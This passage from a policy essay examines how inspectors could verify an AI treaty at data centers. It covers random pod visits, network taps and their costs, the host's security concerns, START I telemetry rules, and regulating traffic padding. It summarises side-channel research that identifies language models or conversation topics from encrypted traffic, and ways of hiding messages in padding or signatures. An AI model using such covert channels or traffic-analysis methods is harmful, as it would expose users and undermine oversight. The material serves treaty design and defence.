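Inspectors should therefore reserve some visits for randomly chosen pods. Two random visits a week for 13 weeks would have a 2.6% chance of reaching one particular pod out of 1,000. If a run occupied 100 pods, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be about 94%. This assumes that inspectors would recognize training and that the operator could not move the run before they arrived.

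Nuclear inspectors have faced similar choices. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements.

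An AI treaty could set the same four goals. The smallest run that matters would largely determine D, and the time allowed for detection would limit n. Negotiators could then check whether they could meet their targets for both misses and false alarms. For example, if D were 0.0001 per minute and the limit were 30 days, they could not get the miss rate below 27% with a 1% false-alarm rate unless they added other checks.

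Even a test that met all four goals would cover only the places where inspectors used it. Baker and colleagues estimate that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater will look for the method least likely to be detected. If months of traffic records would expose 99.9% of hidden runs at declared sites, but the parties had only a 60% chance of finding a secret data center, a state that could build one would face about a 60% chance of being caught.

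## How much access will the host allow?

An inspector has advantages over an eavesdropper only if the host state grants them. Bandwidth caps, stored records and follow-up visits all need the host's consent, and each could give a foreign government a way to steal something. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. If the host grants too little, the inspector may end up with the same evidence as an eavesdropper on an encrypted line.

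### From outside observation to physical inspection

The table sorts the main kinds of access into five levels and shows which assumption of website-fingerprinting research each level removes. These matches are inferences, and the levels are based on researchers' proposals, not governments' negotiating positions.

| Level of access | What the inspector can do | Fingerprinting assumption it removes |
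|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | Study satellite images, power infrastructure and encrypted internet traffic | None |
| Boundary taps | Record, and perhaps re-time, everything that enters or leaves the site | The observer can only listen |
| Internal taps | Record traffic between machines, or a sample of it | The observer sees only one connection |
| Content checks | Have trusted computers read stored data and rerun the work | The observer never gets past the encryption |
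| Physical inspection | Trace cables, count chips and look for hidden links | The observer has no say over the hardware |

Harack and colleagues expect outside observation to reveal broad features of another state's AI program, such as its investment in chips and power, but not what the chips are computing. Encrypted traffic to customers reveals somewhat more, though only about serving. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models on their own server. Using only the size, timing and direction of packets, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was 92%.

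An inspector could use this method to check which approved model is answering customers. But the test was closed-world, meaning the classifier could only choose among models it already knew, so it would mislabel a secret model as an approved one.

Boundary taps record everything that crosses the edge of the site. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that in theory no other taps would be needed, because the operator has to send instructions in and get results out. In practice, some hidden messages would get through, and the tap has to be placed where the traffic is unencrypted. Cankaya expects traffic at the edge of a data center to be unencrypted in many cases. But if a gateway inside the building decrypts the traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, a tap between the gateway and the outside network would record only encrypted data, so a treaty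 should specify where the taps go.

More access doesn't always expose more secrets. The simplest bandwidth cap requires inspectors to enter the building, but they look only at a switch and some cables and never handle data. A host that worries mainly about theft might prefer these visits to a tap that records everything.

### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's cost estimate for boundary taps starts with a group of 256 NVIDIA chips that serves a DeepSeek model and produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in its own message of about 250 bytes, most of which is packaging, so the group sends about 96 megabytes a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send roughly 600 gigabits a second.

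To be cautious, Cankaya then assumed 100 times as much traffic. Recording it would take about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data center built by the AI company xAI. The $885,000 covers only materials, not guards, installation or the computers that later check the records.

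Internal links are harder to tap, as Cankaya's estimates show:

| Where the taps go | What they record | Cost as a share of the data center | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's boundary | Customers' requests, answers and remote logins | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in ordinary traffic |
| Links to storage | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a model | 0.3% to 0.5% | Short bursts at close to full speed |
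| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% | Too much data to record, and little light to spare |
| Copper links inside racks | Traffic between neighboring chips | No estimate | Manufacturers would have to help |

The optical links that connect one group of 256 chips to other groups can carry about 205 terabits a second, roughly 270,000 times what the group sends to customers. Nobody could store that much data for long. Tapping a link also weakens its signal, because the splitter diverts 5% to 10% of the light. Even a small loss would cause more failures across a large site, and a brief fault on one link can disrupt a whole training run.

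A splitter doesn't work on copper. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and resend it, which adds delay, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year to start manufacturing such taps. The groups of chips joined by copper are also growing, from 72 chips today to a planned 576. Google's pods can exceed 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside one, and its traffic would never cross a tap placed between pods.

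Cankaya proposes sampling the optical links at random. Every link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one link in 256 at a time to the recording equipment. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic and cost about $25,000 for each group of chips. The operator couldn't predict which link was being recorded. The numbers in a single set of gradients are effectively unique, so the operator would have to show which declared job produced them.

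### What the host has to protect

Cankaya's working paper on verification assumes the worst about both sides. The inspector may represent a government that is working with its own companies to steal the host's model weights, code and training data. That government could try to get them out through the monitoring equipment, through a hidden signal that escapes the building, or by recruiting the inspectors and guards. The paper suggests that the host could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

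The host also has to protect its customers, and records that contain no text can still expose them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect from encrypted traffic whether someone was asking a chatbot about the legality of money laundering. They put 100 versions of the question to 28 models, 100 times each, and mixed them with about 11,700 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, their best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

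McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, an observer could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The projection goes well beyond the data, as they acknowledge, because 11,700 unrelated questions are too few to measure such a low false positive rate.

An inspector may want to record the size and timing of every packet for later analysis. These records would help to expose a disguised training run, but they could also reveal what customers asked about, so the host would have a good reason to refuse. The inspector could instead keep detailed records only for the links between groups of chips. For the links to customers, it would keep only totals added up over many users.

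Arms control negotiators have also been suspicious of the inspector's equipment. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States considered a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would receive digitally signed messages, whose signatures it could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden messages. Ten hidden bits could identify one silo out of 1,000.

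The history of this trick is less certain than the mathematics behind it. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency thought that the trick worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent. The blog relied on an account that Simmons wrote 20 years after the discovery, and one of its readers doubted the historical background. The example still shows why a host would object to a device whose messages it can read but not fully explain.

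*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes how Simmons's field went on to look for a system that both sides could trust even if each expected the other to cheat. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose has the same aim, and it gives the inspector's device almost no control over its output. The device sends only hashes, which the host can check. It could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so the host's own equipment would re-time them. The inspector would check that the host had not altered the hashes.

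Baker and colleagues warn more broadly that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit it to large-scale computing. If the verification equipment could also shut down chips, they would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### How the inspector can lose its advantage

A host can agree to taps and still leave the inspector with little more than an eavesdropper has, for example by encrypting its internal links. An operator that uses ordinary encryption can store the keys for later checks, but some newer chips are designed to keep the keys inside the hardware, where even the operator can't get them. An inspector who recorded traffic encrypted by those chips would be in the same position as a Tor observer.

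Cankaya reports that NVIDIA is moving toward this kind of encryption, while chips from Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between them. An operator could have a legitimate reason to adopt it, because it protects customers from the operator's own staff. Cankaya would leave the monitored links unencrypted and argues that boundary taps could protect customers instead, by exposing an operator who sent customer data out of the building. The taps would expose a leak only after it happened, and some customers may not accept that.

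Limits on checking can have the same effect as encryption. If the host doesn't have to explain any samples, the inspector can only use them as input for a classifier. Suppose that 1% of the samples from a site's internal links come from secret training, and that a content check always recognizes them. If the treaty allows 1,000 checks during the run, the inspector has a 99.996% chance of finding at least one. If the host allows only 30, the chance is 26%. The number of samples the host must explain matters much more than the share of traffic the taps record.

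Negotiators could also agree on what happens when a host refuses a check. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear nonproliferation rules, inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. An AI treaty could make the refusal itself a violation.

### When concealment is itself a violation

START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, applied this idea to missile tests. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, and each side listened to the other's. The treaty remained in force for 15 years, until December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

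The treaty required the side conducting a test to broadcast all these measurements (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *START I Treaty*). That side could not encrypt or jam them, send them in a narrow beam, or store them in a capsule for later recovery. The telemetry protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, also required it to hand over recordings within 50 days of the flight.

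Encrypting the measurements was itself a breach, so the other side didn't have to prove that they hid a forbidden missile. A similar rule would help an AI inspector, who may be able to tell that an operator is padding its traffic long before finding out what the padding hides.

START I also allowed some secrecy. The side testing a missile chose what to measure, and each side could encrypt or encapsulate its measurements in up to eleven tests a year. A test that used both methods counted as two. The treaty separately banned hiding weapons from satellites and other remote monitoring, but it exempted ordinary covers and shelters at missile bases.

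Other provisions made monitoring easier by setting rules for how equipment looked. Trains that carried a given type of missile had to have one standard arrangement, and most exceptions required notice. Mobile launchers used only to train crews had to look different from real ones. The right-hand column of the table lists inferences about how these rules might apply to data centers.

| Rule in START I | Possible rule for a data center |
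|---|---|
| No encryption of missile telemetry | No encryption on monitored links that the operator can't later undo |
| No jamming | No dummy traffic on monitored links without a declared purpose |
| The testing side chooses what to measure | The treaty fixes what the taps record, to close this gap |
| Up to eleven exempt tests a year | A quota of exempt machines or hours |
| Recordings due within 50 days | A deadline for producing stored data |
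| One standard train arrangement, with notice of most exceptions | Declared traffic patterns, with notice of changes |
| Crew-training launchers that look different from real ones | Serving machines with links that are visibly too slow for large training runs |

The quota of exempt machines would have to be too small for the smallest training run that the treaty prohibits. A state that hid a few missile tests still had to reveal the others, but an operator could otherwise train an entire model on the exempt machines.

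Data center traffic also differs from missile telemetry in that customers depend on its secrecy, which is the main difficulty with a ban on padding.

### Padding that protects customers

Some AI companies now pad their responses for the same reason that Tor users want padding. McDonald and Bar Or began warning companies about their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to act, and several never answered.

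OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed response, a method that the internet company Cloudflare adopted in 2024 after an earlier attack. McDonald and Bar Or tested this and two other defenses on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
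| Adding dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, although the scores remained high. But in *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, even though the companies involved had begun to pad or disguise their traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues tested simpler measures and found that rewording the prompts cut their classifier's accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

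AI companies have good reason to use more padding. A treaty that banned it would expose customers to anyone who can watch their internet connections, including governments that punish people for what they ask an AI. A ban would also give operators a respectable argument against the whole inspection scheme. But if the treaty allowed any padding that an operator called a privacy measure, a cheater could use the same excuse.

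### Declared padding

A treaty could avoid this conflict by regulating where operators add padding. Customers need protection on the public internet, while the inspector mainly needs to see the traffic between the chips. *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defense against a different attack on AI services, shows that operators can disguise customers' traffic without altering the traffic between the chips. The chips work at full speed, and a gateway between them and the customers delays some responses so that their timing reveals less. An inspector's tap on the chips' side of such a gateway would record the traffic before the gateway altered it, while an eavesdropper outside would see only the altered version.

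Operators would then have little reason to add dummy traffic between groups of chips in a guarded building. Some software may still send dummy traffic for technical reasons, so a total ban would probably put honest operators in violation. The treaty could instead require operators to declare what dummy traffic they send, how much, and which program produces it.

A limit on the amount of added traffic would also help. The heaviest defense that McDonald and Bar Or tested raised traffic to two or three times its original level. If an operator were likewise allowed to triple its serving traffic inside the data center, ordinary pretraining would still move about 33,000 times as much data, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate. Reinforcement learning would be easier to hide. Sending one full copy of DeepSeek-R1 a day would take about 11 times the traffic of ordinary serving, which is over the limit,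 but smaller updates might fit within it.

The content of the padding needs a rule too, because padding can carry hidden messages out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues were concerned about a leak of 0.1 bits per token in a model's answers. If the operator could freely fill one byte of padding per token, the padding would carry eight bits per token, 80 times as much. The customer's software discards the padding, so nobody would notice a change in the service. Even if the padding contained only zeros, the operator could send a message by choosing its length.

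One solution may be to also use the jointly generated random numbers that Cankaya and colleagues propose for packet headers to set the length and content of the padding. If both sides kept the numbers secret, an eavesdropper still couldn't predict the padding, but the inspector could check that the operator had added exactly what the numbers required. Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI services.

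Operators would need to change their padding quickly when researchers discover a new attack on customers. If every change required the inspector's approval, customers might remain exposed for months. A better rule might let the operator make the change at once, notify the inspector, and keep enough data to recreate both versions. If the operator failed to declare a change, the inspector would first request an explanation, then carry out a content check and, if necessary, a visit. Cankaya's working paper recommends agreeing on such steps in advance, so that an investigation ends by finding either technical error or deliberate cheating.

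These rules cover only dummy data. The host could still invent customers, so the inspector would also have to check who sent the requests or limit the total traffic.
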